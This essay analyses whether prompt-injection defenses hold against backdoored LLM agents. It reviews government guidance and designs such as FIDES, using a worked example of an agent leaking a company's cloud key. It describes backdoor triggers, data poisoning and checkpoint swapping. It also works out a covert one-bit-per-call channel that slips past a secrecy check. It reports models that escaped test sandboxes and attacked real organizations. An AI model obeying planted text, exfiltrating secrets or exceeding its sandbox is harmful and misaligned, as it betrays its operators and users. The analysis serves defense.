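# Do prompt-injection defenses hold when an attacker controls the model's weights?

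## Attacks through input and attacks through weights

Prompt injection and backdoors are two ways to make a large language model act for an attacker instead of its user. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker shapes the weights so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen pattern, and then does what the attacker wanted.

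Much of the security advice for AI systems that use tools grew out of prompt injection and is about being wary of the text a model reads. With a backdoor, the text may be harmless, but someone has tampered with the model itself. To work out which advice still helps in that case, we need to understand fairly exactly how the two attacks work.

### How an agent turns text into action

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called the harness, connects it to tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as running the tests in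 a folder. The harness carries out the tool call on the computer, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a plain message and the turn ends.

This accumulated text is the model's context. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the contents of files and the output of commands all sit in one sequence, and the model computes its next words from all of it. Codex gives each item a role, with system instructions ranking highest, but the ranking works only if the model has learned to follow it. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes prompt injection to models' inability to reliably distinguish instructions from the data around them. Because the harness resends the history each time, a hostile sentence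 that enters at the third step is usually still in the context at the fortieth.

The model's text can affect the computer only if the harness accepts it as a tool call. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) examine this from the attacker's side in *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study of backdoored agents. A harmful command in ordinary prose does nothing because no parser picks it up. Harnesses also use different formats, so the attacker's text has to match the format of the victim's harness.

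### Two definitions

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates direct from indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect injection, the attacker alters a document, web page or other resource that the system processes while working for someone else. Indirect injection matters more for agents because it harms the user who asked for help.

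A backdoor, as Microsoft puts it in a post announcing a backdoor scanner, is a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The pattern that activates it is the trigger, and the action that follows is the payload. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the idea as a rule with two branches. Slightly simplified, it is:

$$
p_\theta(a \mid c) =
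\begin{cases}
p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid c) & \text{if } T(c) = 1,\\
p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid c) & \text{if } T(c) = 0.
\end{cases}
$$

θ is the model's weights and *a* is its output or action. *c* is everything that affects that choice, which Matsuoka splits into the conversation, the surroundings (including retrieved documents), stored memory and the state of the harness. *T* is a test that equals 1 when the trigger is present. The attacker wants the upper branch to work reliably and the lower branch to match a clean model, with as few accidental activations as possible.

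The formula describes the model's behavior, and the model file contains no literal "if" statement. Microsoft's post contrasts this with malware in a model file, which runs as soon as someone loads the model and contains code that a conventional scanner can look for. Matsuoka adds that the same two-branch rule can also be stored outside the weights, in an agent's saved memory or in a plug-in, and that the resulting tool calls may look identical. Only a rule in the weights is a model backdoor, and replacing the model would not remove a rule stored elsewhere.

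The test *T* can be nearly anything the model can recognize: a rare string of characters, a date, an organization's name, the presence of a particular tool, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, sort triggers by whether the attacker has to deliver them. A rare string never occurs in normal use, so someone must plant it where the agent will read it, while an ordinary string can appear without the attacker's help. They tested an ordinary trigger, any file path containing the name of a particular AI company, which could occur on that company's own machines during normal work.

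### One task, two attacks

Zeng and colleagues illustrate their attack with a coding agent, and the same example can illustrate both kinds of attack. A company gives the agent command-line access to a machine that holds a key to the company's cloud account. A developer tells the agent that the automated tests are failing in the company's payments repository (the shared store of a project's code) and asks it to find and fix the fault.

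Suppose first that no one has tampered with the model's weights. The agent runs the tests, gets an error message, searches for it, and opens a page where an attacker has planted instructions for AI agents to send the key to an outside server as part of the repair. The instructions enter the context, the model emits a tool call that sends the key, and the harness runs the call.

Suppose that every page is clean but the model has a backdoor triggered by the repository's name. The developer's request contains that name, so it triggers the backdoor before the agent opens any files. The model emits the same tool call, and the harness runs it. Zeng and colleagues also describe a variant triggered by the name of a production server that appears later in a test's output. That backdoor stays inactive until the agent has reached a machine worth attacking.

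Using a repository's name as the trigger also helps the attacker avoid detection. Banerjee, who studies tampering with AI systems, points to a trade-off between reach and concealment. A backdoor that activates in all American code would do enormous damage, but somebody would quite plausibly notice it in testing before release. One that activates on an obscure string can stay hidden, but it affects only the code that contains the string. That limit doesn't matter to an attacker who is targeting only the payments repository, and the model's developer has no reason to test that repository's name.

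### What each attacker controls and knows

| | Prompt-injection attacker | Backdoor attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Some of the text the agent reads | Some influence over the weights |
| Acts | While the agent is in use | Before deployment, and again at run time only if the trigger needs planting |
| Hostile text at run time | Always necessary | Unnecessary if the trigger is ordinary text |
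| Advance knowledge of the defenses | Published designs, plus whatever probing reveals | Published designs; an insider may know much more |
| Later changes | Rewrites the text at will | Cannot revise the weights from outside, but can change what the payload fetches |

*On the Privacy of LLMs (2026)* divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, in which the adversary corrupts the weights, and an activation phase, in which the adversary supplies an input containing the trigger. The division is useful, but the paper's account of activation is too narrow for agents. In the payments example, the developer unknowingly supplies the trigger, and the attacker may have been inactive for months.

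An attacker can also combine the two attacks. Chen and colleagues study a backdoor that makes the model obey whatever injected text a certain marker surrounds, and ignore the user, rather than perform a fixed action. Without the marker, the model does what the user asked. This attack needs hostile text at run time, as any prompt injection does, but the backdoor in the weights makes the model obey that text.

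Attackers who control only the input and attackers who control the weights differ less in their knowledge of the defenses than it first appears. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) evaluates prompt-injection defenses under that assumption. It considers attackers with access ranging from the full weights ("white-box") to only the model's replies ("black-box"), all with a great deal of computing power. According to *Learning to Inject* (2026), however, an attacker in a realistic deployment cannot see how an injection affects the victim's work, and so must tune it beforehand on a substitute model. This handicap is limited, since attack text developed on openly available models can transfer to closed ones, according to NIST.

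The backdoor attacker lacks other information. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attacker posts documents on the web and knows nothing about the model's architecture, the system prompt, the tools or the conversation format. In the scenario Zeng and colleagues consider, the attacker holds the checkpoint, the saved file of weights, but does not control the victim's harness, instructions or machine. This attacker acts before a company installs the agent, so the company can choose permissions and filters that the attacker did not anticipate.

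How much fixed weights help the defender depends on the defense. In Chen and colleagues' work, the attacker aims to keep the triggered behavior unchanged whatever anti-injection training the developer adds later. Popular defenses are also public, so someone preparing a checkpoint can test it against them before release. The payload is easier to change than the weights. Hu's group and Zeng's group both consider a short command that downloads a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker can rewrite that script at any time after deployment.

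### Ways into the weights

An attacker can poison pretraining data without inside access by publishing text on the public web, where developers collect much of their data. NIST describes one method in which a dataset circulates as a list of web addresses, and an attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces their content. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with models, call this route "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. The amount of poisoned text needed is still modest. They cite an Anthropic finding that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues had a harder goal, an agent that runs a command, and mostly poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens (word fragments). Their largest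 model still showed some effect at 1/200 of that amount.

Fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent, gives attackers a more precise way in. Banerjee and Aarne think this route is mostly open to insiders, because AI companies keep their fine-tuning data private and an insider can also study the filters and write poisoned examples that pass them. Chen and colleagues describe how outsiders could do it, either by publishing a large, useful dataset with a small poisoned portion or by signing up as paid data labelers. The insider view seems right for the biggest developers, but not for the many firms that fine-tune an open model on downloaded data.

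An attacker can also skip the training data and publish an altered checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues observe that people often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of the original from a public hub, so downloading weights modified by a third party is routine. Their own method edits fewer than ten neurons. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI model, given write access to another model's weights and a plain-language instruction, inserted working backdoors, sometimes by changing very few parameters.

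Finally, an insider with write access, or an intruder using an employee's credentials, can tamper with the weights inside the company that makes or runs the model. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the real one with it, bypassing every check on the training data. They give direct editing a lower priority because it leaves traces, but their examples are edits that break the model, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise that visibly raises its error. The edits that Zeng and colleagues made leave ordinary predictions almost unchanged, so a developer watching the error curve could easily miss them. Comparing the file's checksum, a short fingerprint of its contents, with a signed record would reveal that the file had changed.

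Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and largely discount criminals, reasoning that tampering with a model earns less than ransomware or data theft. That is plausible for a chatbot, but criminals could use a backdoor in an agent that holds a company's cloud key to steal data, so Banerjee and Aarne seem to underestimate the threat from criminals.

### Reading weights and changing them

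Reading a model's weights and changing them give an attacker different powers, though people often call both "access to the weights". NIST lists an attacker's knowledge of the weights separately from "model control", the ability to modify them. Banerjee and Aarne use the older vocabulary of information security, in which stealing a model violates confidentiality and backdooring it violates integrity. The research organization RAND (2024) covers only theft, copying and mimicry in its report on securing model weights, and leaves integrity out of scope.

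A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without limits or logs, inspect its internal states, and test prompt injections on the exact model the victim uses. The testing may be more useful than access to the internals, because Nasr and colleagues found that attacks using the model's gradients (how its output shifts with small changes to the input) are still unreliable for language models. They generally recommend searching over text directly. Stealing a copy doesn't change the deployed model. If the thief adds a backdoor to the stolen copy, only that copy has it, unless the thief also gets it onto the victim's servers or persuades people to download it.

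An attacker can also change weights without reading them. The web poisoner in the study by Hu and colleagues never sees the model, so perfect secrecy would not have stopped the attack. A company that runs an open model has every reason to check that its copy is the one the developer released, even though the weights are not secret. RAND's remark that securing particular copies has no further value once a developer has made a model public is therefore true only of secrecy.

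In the payments repository example, the prompt injection and the backdoor both send the key out through the same tool call. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions can catch the injection, because the hostile web page contains a paragraph of them. It has nothing to detect in the backdoor version, where the only incoming text is a developer's request that mentions a repository by name. A harness rule that blocks connections to unknown servers works the same way in both versions because it applies to the tool call itself. For most real controls, it is harder to tell whether they depend on where the bad instruction came from.

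## What government guidance assumes about the model

Government agencies and standards bodies now publish a lot of guidance for companies that deploy agents. They seldom state their assumptions about the model, but readers can usually infer them from who misbehaves in the cases described. In some documents, an outsider plants hostile text and the model obeys it. In others, the agent breaks the rules without any attacker. Hardly any describe a case where someone has altered the model.

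### The confusable deputy

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security professionals against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, though many of them find the comparison natural. The NCSC published the post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a field on a web page, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

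Such a fix isn't possible in a language model, because its context is a single sequence of text. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but the model processes it the same way it processes instructions. Researchers are trying to mark data, detect attacks, and train models to rank instructions above data. David C argues that these methods all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

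This argument shows only that nothing in a model's design guarantees the boundary. Training might still make failures rare. But an attacker can keep rephrasing an injection and needs only one version to work, so a low average failure rate is not very reassuring. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) takes the same view, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, and urges companies to put controls in the harness. ASD has also issued guidance on how the harness affects an agent's security.

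David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no fix removes the risk, and says that an organization that can't tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

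For everyone else, the advice is to limit the damage. Designers should assume that an injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. They should constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time, and rely less on keeping hostile text out. David C also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that reads email from strangers should therefore have only the tools its operator would give a stranger.

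The diagnosis in this reasoning, that the model is a confused deputy, assumes an honest model that would serve its user if nobody fed it hostile text. But the backdoored agent in the payments example sends out the company's cloud key after reading only the developer's own request, so the attacker has no confusion to exploit.

The main design advice still applies when the weights are compromised, because the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools is the same whether the attacker reaches them through a web page or through the weights. However, the backdoor changes which sessions are at risk. Under the Willison and Bista rule, the agent's privileges drop when outside text arrives. In the payments example, all the text comes from a trusted developer, so the agent still has the developer's full privileges when the backdoor activates. Basing trust in the agent on what it has read, as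 the rule does, assumes that the weights contain no hostile instruction.

David C's monitoring advice similarly assumes that attackers will probably have to refine an injection against the live system, so failed tool calls may give early warning. A backdoor attacker can refine the injection before releasing the checkpoint, so a defender shouldn't count on that warning.

The UK government's *AI Insights* page on prompt risks, last updated in March 2026, covers prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to drop its safety rules) and mentions data poisoning only in a list of other attacks. Some of its advice would also help against attacks beyond these two. It advises developers to check a model's responses before passing them on, and to repeat their safety tests when they change models, because safeguards rarely transfer fully between versions or vendors. It also advises them to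 watch for vendors' updates on known vulnerabilities. That assumes a vendor acting in the user's interest, which an altered checkpoint on a public hub may not have.

### Actions that nobody instructed

By the autumn of 2026, governments were concerned with a different problem, that of models acting against real targets during testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed over the summer that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), describes an evaluation in which its own agents went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened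 internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the evaluations.

The United States responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST published jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Johnson notes that the US government now prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, and calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models.

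NIST and its partner agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies classify actions that result from a prompt injection or an "intentionally backdoored model" as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

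Suppose the agent in the payments repository sends the cloud key to an outside server. This is a control incident if a clean model does it on its own, perhaps as a misguided shortcut, but not if a hostile web page or a backdoor causes it. With a backdoor, the "instruction" is in the weights, and the developer who activated it didn't know it existed.

It makes sense to draw the line there because organizations already have procedures for attacks, and the agencies wanted a category for agents that go wrong without an attacker. A second footnote quotes the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes any event that jeopardizes the integrity of information or an information system without lawful authority. If an intruder swaps a company's checkpoint, that plainly meets the definition. NIST and its partners separate the two kinds of incident by role, with the AI as the source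 of the trouble in a control incident and systems or data as the target in a cybersecurity incident. A backdoored agent can be both source and target, since someone tampers with the model and its tool calls then harm something else.

The definition is harder to apply during an incident. The logs should contain the hostile page after a prompt injection, but after a backdoor with an ordinary trigger they contain a normal request followed by a harmful action, just as they would in a control incident. To classify the event correctly, investigators would have to establish that somebody had tampered with the weights. They might never look for tampering, and might conclude that the model had misbehaved on its own. A team that follows the definition should therefore keep a copy of the exact checkpoint that was running, and finish investigating before it calls the action "uninstructed".

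Other official descriptions of the same subject draw the boundary differently. NSA's (2026) press release on the key practices describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world effects that fall outside the user's intent. Taken literally, this includes both the backdoor and the prompt injection, because the developer intended neither. The footnote is more careful and should prevail, but someone who reads only the release would classify these cases differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a report on a May workshop, uses a broader category of AI "incidents" that includes attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists an update to NIST's general incident-response guidelines as future work, so the backdoor case belongs to ordinary incident response, which NIST has not yet revised for AI.

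Although the definition excludes backdoors, most of the technical controls in the key practices presume very little good behavior from the model. NIST and its partners tell developers to:

- give agents only the access their tasks require
- use infrastructure once and then discard it
- send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible
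- build ways to stop an agent quickly
- expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently

None of these recommendations depends on why the agent misbehaves. But the advice to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task helps only if the model follows those instructions.

The agencies also tell developers to monitor channels through which an agent could copy model weights. This protects against the weights leaking, but a backdoor requires someone to have changed them. For recovery, the agencies mainly advise verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. Stronger containment would limit a backdoored agent, but restarting it from the same checkpoint would restart the backdoor too. The agencies do include supply-chain risk management and clean recovery baselines among the established practices that preparation relies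 on, and a clean baseline would help if it predates the tampering.

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) gives similar advice. It covers tests in which agents have credentials, network access or the ability to run code, or in which testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards. ASD warns against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns.

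The official guidance that recommends the least trust in the model is mainly for people who test models. ASD excludes production environments, and the American agencies say only that their practices "may also apply" to organizations that deploy highly capable agents. But a company that downloads a modified checkpoint and gives it a cloud key has at least as much reason to distrust the model as a laboratory testing a model it trained itself.

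### Where poisoned models appear

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* had already separated backdoors from other threats in January 2026. It sorts risks from the model into three classes. The first is adversarial attacks during training or use, such as indirect prompt injection and data poisoning. The second is models with intentionally placed backdoors. The third is models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten security, for instance by meeting a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose.

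The classes overlap. Hu and colleagues created backdoors by poisoning pretraining data, so their attack belongs to the first class by its method and the second by its result. NIST may have meant a developer or insider who deliberately builds a backdoor, though it doesn't say so. The classification is still a better starting point than a list of prompt attacks, because it covers hostile text, tampered models and clean models that misbehave.

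NIST's questions cover backdoors less than its classification does. Its example of a model-level control is training for robustness to prompt injection, and it gives no equivalent for backdoors. It lists agent designs "with trusted models" among the newer defenses that organizations have begun to use, but a backdoored model can't be trusted. NIST does ask a supply-chain question about what documentation model developers could give the companies that build on their models, but that question isn't on the shorter list for respondents with limited time. The notice requests evidence and doesn't tell anyone what to do.

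ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the broadest operational advice. The Australian agency wrote it with CISA, NSA and the cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The first attack it describes is a prompt injection, in which a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware, but most of the document is about excessive privileges, weak identity checks, poor configuration, connections between agents and unclear accountability. In one scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent was authorized to take those actions.

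The six agencies mention tampering with the model only briefly. They describe data poisoning as corrupted or malicious training data that degrades or biases an agent's decisions. That fits an attack meant to make a model worse, but a backdoor attacker wants ordinary performance to stay the same. So their advice to treat degraded or unusual performance as a possible sign of compromise would catch a clumsy attacker more easily than a careful one. They list "model manipulation" and "supply chain tampering" among the ways an agent might go rogue, but don't explain either. They use "trigger" to mean any condition that starts an agent working, rather than an input that activates a backdoor.

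The agencies warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, which steals data or disables defenses through its legitimate access while appearing to function normally. That description fits a backdoored agent very well. Both the warning and the agencies' most cautious recommendation, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, apply however the attacker compromised the agent. The payments agent goes against that recommendation when it runs on a machine with a key to the company's cloud account. The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as sending data out of the network.

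The advice from ASD and its partners on third-party components comes closest to a control on the model itself. They say organizations should verify that each component comes from a trusted source, keep a registry of approved components, and consult guidance on software bills of materials, which list what a product contains. The components they name are tools and other agents. A downloaded model would reasonably count as well, but they don't say so. They also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running expected and unmodified code. An unchanged harness could pass that check with altered weights unless the operator makes the check cover the weights file.

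An appendix sets a much higher standard, under which organizations should use only components that the owner fully understands. No current language model could meet it, and the agencies describe agents' decision-making as opaque. The requirement makes sense for a small software library, but for a model, a company can realistically find out where the checkpoint came from and limit what the model can do.

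For more on tampering, the agencies refer readers to publications including an NSA paper on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems, an ASD paper on supply-chain risks in AI and machine learning, a G7 paper on software bills of materials for AI, and a baseline security standard for "AI Models and Systems" from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. For the NCSC post, David C picked out the steps most relevant to prompt injection from TS 104 223, an ETSI specification with the same title as that standard. Official guidance therefore does cover poisoned data and altered models, but mostly in documents about data, suppliers and general AI security.

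NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates prompt injection, data poisoning and control of the model more clearly than the agent guidance does. A security team could use it to describe the payments backdoor accurately. As a taxonomy, it is less useful for deciding which permissions the payments agent should have.

Official guidance is only partly about prompt injection. The two British texts focus on it. The six-agency advice starts with it but moves on to a much wider set of failures, and the October and November documents are mainly about agents that exceed their tasks without an attacker's help. Most of the guidance mentions model tampering, but agencies usually treat it as a supply-chain problem with its own controls: known sources, registries, bills of materials and protected training data.

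That division of labor is reasonable as long as the supply-chain checks work, but a trusted source can pass on a backdoor without knowing it. If a reputable developer trains on poisoned web text, its model may contain a backdoor even though every record of the model's origin is accurate. The guidance on agents includes general precautions, such as the six agencies' advice to use overlapping defenses and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It doesn't specify which defenses customers can still rely on if the model itself is hostile.

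| Document | Main threat | Assumption about the model | Main controls | Altered or poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C, NCSC post, December 2025 | Prompt injection | Serves its user unless hostile text confuses it | Deterministic limits on actions, lower privileges after outside input, monitoring | No discussion |
| *AI Insights*, March 2026 | Prompt injection and jailbreaking | Comes from a cooperative vendor | Checks on inputs and outputs, repeated testing, vendor updates | Data poisoning in a list only |
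| NIST, request for information, January 2026 | Attacks on models, backdoors, and misbehavior by clean models | Differs by class of risk | None prescribed; asks for evidence | Backdoors have their own class; data poisoning sits with prompt injection |
| ASD and partners, agentic AI services, May 2026 | Prompt injection first, then privilege, configuration and other failures | Fallible and open to compromise; origin is a separate check | Low-risk tasks, least privilege, human approval, isolation, component checks | Brief mentions; companion papers on data and supply chains |
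| NIST, NSA and CISA, key practices, October 2026 | Agents that exceed their instructions | May exploit any weakness, but no attacker directs it | Least privilege, restricted networks, monitoring, shutdown | A footnote excludes backdoors as the primary cause of a control incident |
| ASD, testing environments, November 2026 | Unexpected or unauthorized actions during tests | Built-in safeguards may be weak or switched off | Containment, short-lived credentials, emergency shutdown | Not a stated focus |
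| NIST, attack taxonomy, 2025 | Attacks on machine learning in general | An attacker may influence its inputs, training data or weights | Mainly a classification of attacks | Covers data poisoning and lists control of the model separately |

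## What security proofs assume about the model

Official guidance leaves open which defenses still work when the model itself is hostile. Some research designs are clearer on this because they come with proofs that certain attacks fail, and a proof needs explicit assumptions. Each design has a threat model that specifies what the attacker controls and which parts of the system the designers trust. Designers trying to stop prompt injection usually trust the model that chooses the agent's actions, though a few treat it as potentially hostile.

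### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that aims to stop prompt injections without having to recognize them. The harness gives every piece of data a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written it, and a secrecy label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either source was untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

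A language model complicates this, because nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced a reply. FIDES therefore assumes that all of them did:

$$
\ell_{\text{reply}} = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{tools}}
$$

Here ℓ is a label, and ⊔ combines two labels in the way just described. The tool descriptions normally count as trusted and public, so the reply gets the same label as the context. If one untrusted web page enters the context, every later reply is untrusted too.

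Before the harness runs a tool call, it can apply two checks. The trust check permits a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The secrecy check permits data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. Both checks are deterministic, so no wording can create an exception to them.

With these rules alone, an agent could do very little after opening its first email from a stranger. FIDES avoids this by having the harness store untrusted text in a variable and show the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a later tool. The context therefore stays trusted. Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with injections planted in the data. A plain agent without checks carried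 out 152 injections. With the checks on, the count was zero after the researchers manually removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

Costa and colleagues' threat model treats the language models, the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted. The attacker can tamper only with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. The researchers note that models also make mistakes on trusted data, with similar consequences. But they informally define a safe tool call as one that the model generated from trusted inputs, and a model with a backdoor in its weights can generate a hostile call from such inputs.

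### The payments agent under FIDES

Costa and colleagues don't analyze a backdoored model, so this example applies their rules outside their threat model. Suppose the coding agent in the payments repository from earlier has one tool for reading the cloud key and another for sending data to a server, and that only employees can write to the repository.

| What happens | Prompt injection | Backdoor triggered by the repository's name |
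|---|---|---|
| Developer's request arrives | Context is trusted and public | Context is trusted and public |
| Agent runs the tests | Trusted, company only | Trusted, company only |
| Agent opens the hostile page | Untrusted, company only | Doesn't happen |
| Agent reads the key | Untrusted, company only | Trusted, company only |
| Model asks to send the key out | Fails both checks | Passes the trust check, fails the secrecy check |

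The trust check doesn't stop the backdoor, because the trigger is ordinary text from a trusted developer and nothing in the context is ever labeled untrusted. The secrecy check still works because the attacker isn't on the list of people who may read the key, regardless of who proposed sending it. If the model encodes the key or splits it up, the new text still inherits the secrecy label of the context.

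An operator who used only the trust check would lose this protection. Costa and colleagues point out that secrets could then leave only from a trusted context, so one can assume that the release was intentional. That assumption is sensible for a developer's request and an honest model, but it is false if the model has a backdoor.

The secrecy check also depends on how the operator divides up the tools. Real coding agents often have a shell, a tool that runs any command. A backdoored model could respond to the developer's first message with a single command that reads the key and sends it away. The command's text contains no secret and the context is still public, so a check on the arguments' labels would allow it. A short command that downloads and runs a script can get through in the same way. The operator would need a stricter policy that treats the shell as able to read every secret on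 the machine.

Even with well-separated tools, FIDES doesn't track secrets that an observer could infer from the agent's choices, such as which tool it calls next. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers secrets that the agent copies into an outgoing message. They chose this weaker property because preventing inference as well would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read a secret.

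The channel matters more when an attacker controls the model. Suppose a backdoored model has the key in its context and two harmless public values stored in variables. It can send the first value for a 0 and the second for a 1. Each value has a public label, so the secrecy check passes every time. A 256-bit key would take 256 such messages, which is clumsy but possible for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn. Costa and colleagues describe this kind of leak as limited. That seems fair for an uncompromised model that occasionally reveals something through its decisions, but much less so for a model that an attacker has trained to encode secrets in them.

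### What it costs to label the model untrusted

There is an obvious repair, which Costa and colleagues don't propose. If attackers may have shaped the weights, then the weights are one more untrusted source that influences every reply, and they can have a label of their own:

$$
\ell_{\text{reply}} = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{tools}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{weights}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{weights}} = (\text{untrusted}, \text{public})
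$$

This is correct, but it makes the agent nearly useless for consequential work, because every reply is now untrusted from the first step and the trust check blocks every consequential action. Hiding data in variables no longer helps, because the model itself is the source of the taint, even when it sees only the variable names.

The AgentDojo results give a rough idea of how much the new rule would reduce task completion. Costa and colleagues tested a plain agent that has the same two checks but doesn't hide anything, so its context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads outside data. With an untrusted model, the context becomes untrusted even earlier, so an agent under the new rule shouldn't do any better than this one. The figures below are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack, using OpenAI's older GPT-4o model.

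| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Plain agent with checks (rough ceiling for an untrusted model) | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |

Travel is the exception because an untrusted model can still do many of its tasks. Those tasks use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context, as long as no secrets leak.

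The model could also do a bit more if the operator restricted its replies to a short list of options. FIDES has a mechanism that could be adapted for this. Its labels can record how much information a value can carry, and a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer derived from untrusted text, since an outsider can influence only one bit of it. An operator could treat the model's choice of action in the same way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls such an agent an "action selector", which translates a request into one of several predefined actions. A backdoored customer-service bot built this way could still send a customer to the wrong settings page. The restriction would prevent it from inventing a new action, but would also rule out open-ended work such as debugging the payments repository.

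### Two models, or one model twice

FIDES hides untrusted text, an approach that comes from a more general idea Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present in several versions. In one version, called plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection hidden in a calendar entry can change the text of that email, but it can't add a second recipient or a third step.

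The dual LLM pattern goes further by using two models. A planner chooses the tool calls but never receives untrusted data, which goes to a quarantined model with no tools. If the quarantined model is used to find an address in an email, for example, the planner gets back only a placeholder. Ordinary software replaces the placeholder with the real address when the tool runs.

The effect of a backdoor depends on which of the two models has it. Security proofs already allow for a malicious quarantined model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) lets the attacker choose every answer that model gives, including answers that depend on secrets in the query. In one example, the agent drafts a reply to a stranger's email using the user's private notes. Without labels on the data, the quarantined model can quote the notes in its answer, and the agent sends them. With labels,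 the harness treats any answer based on the notes as private and refuses to send it. Dongol proves that the labeled version is secure for every possible behavior of the quarantined model, but it has a serious drawback, because the harness also refuses to send the honest reply.

A backdoor in the quarantined model therefore gives an attacker little beyond what an injection does. It can corrupt the summary of a clean document, which an injection can't do, but the proof already covers arbitrary answers from the model.

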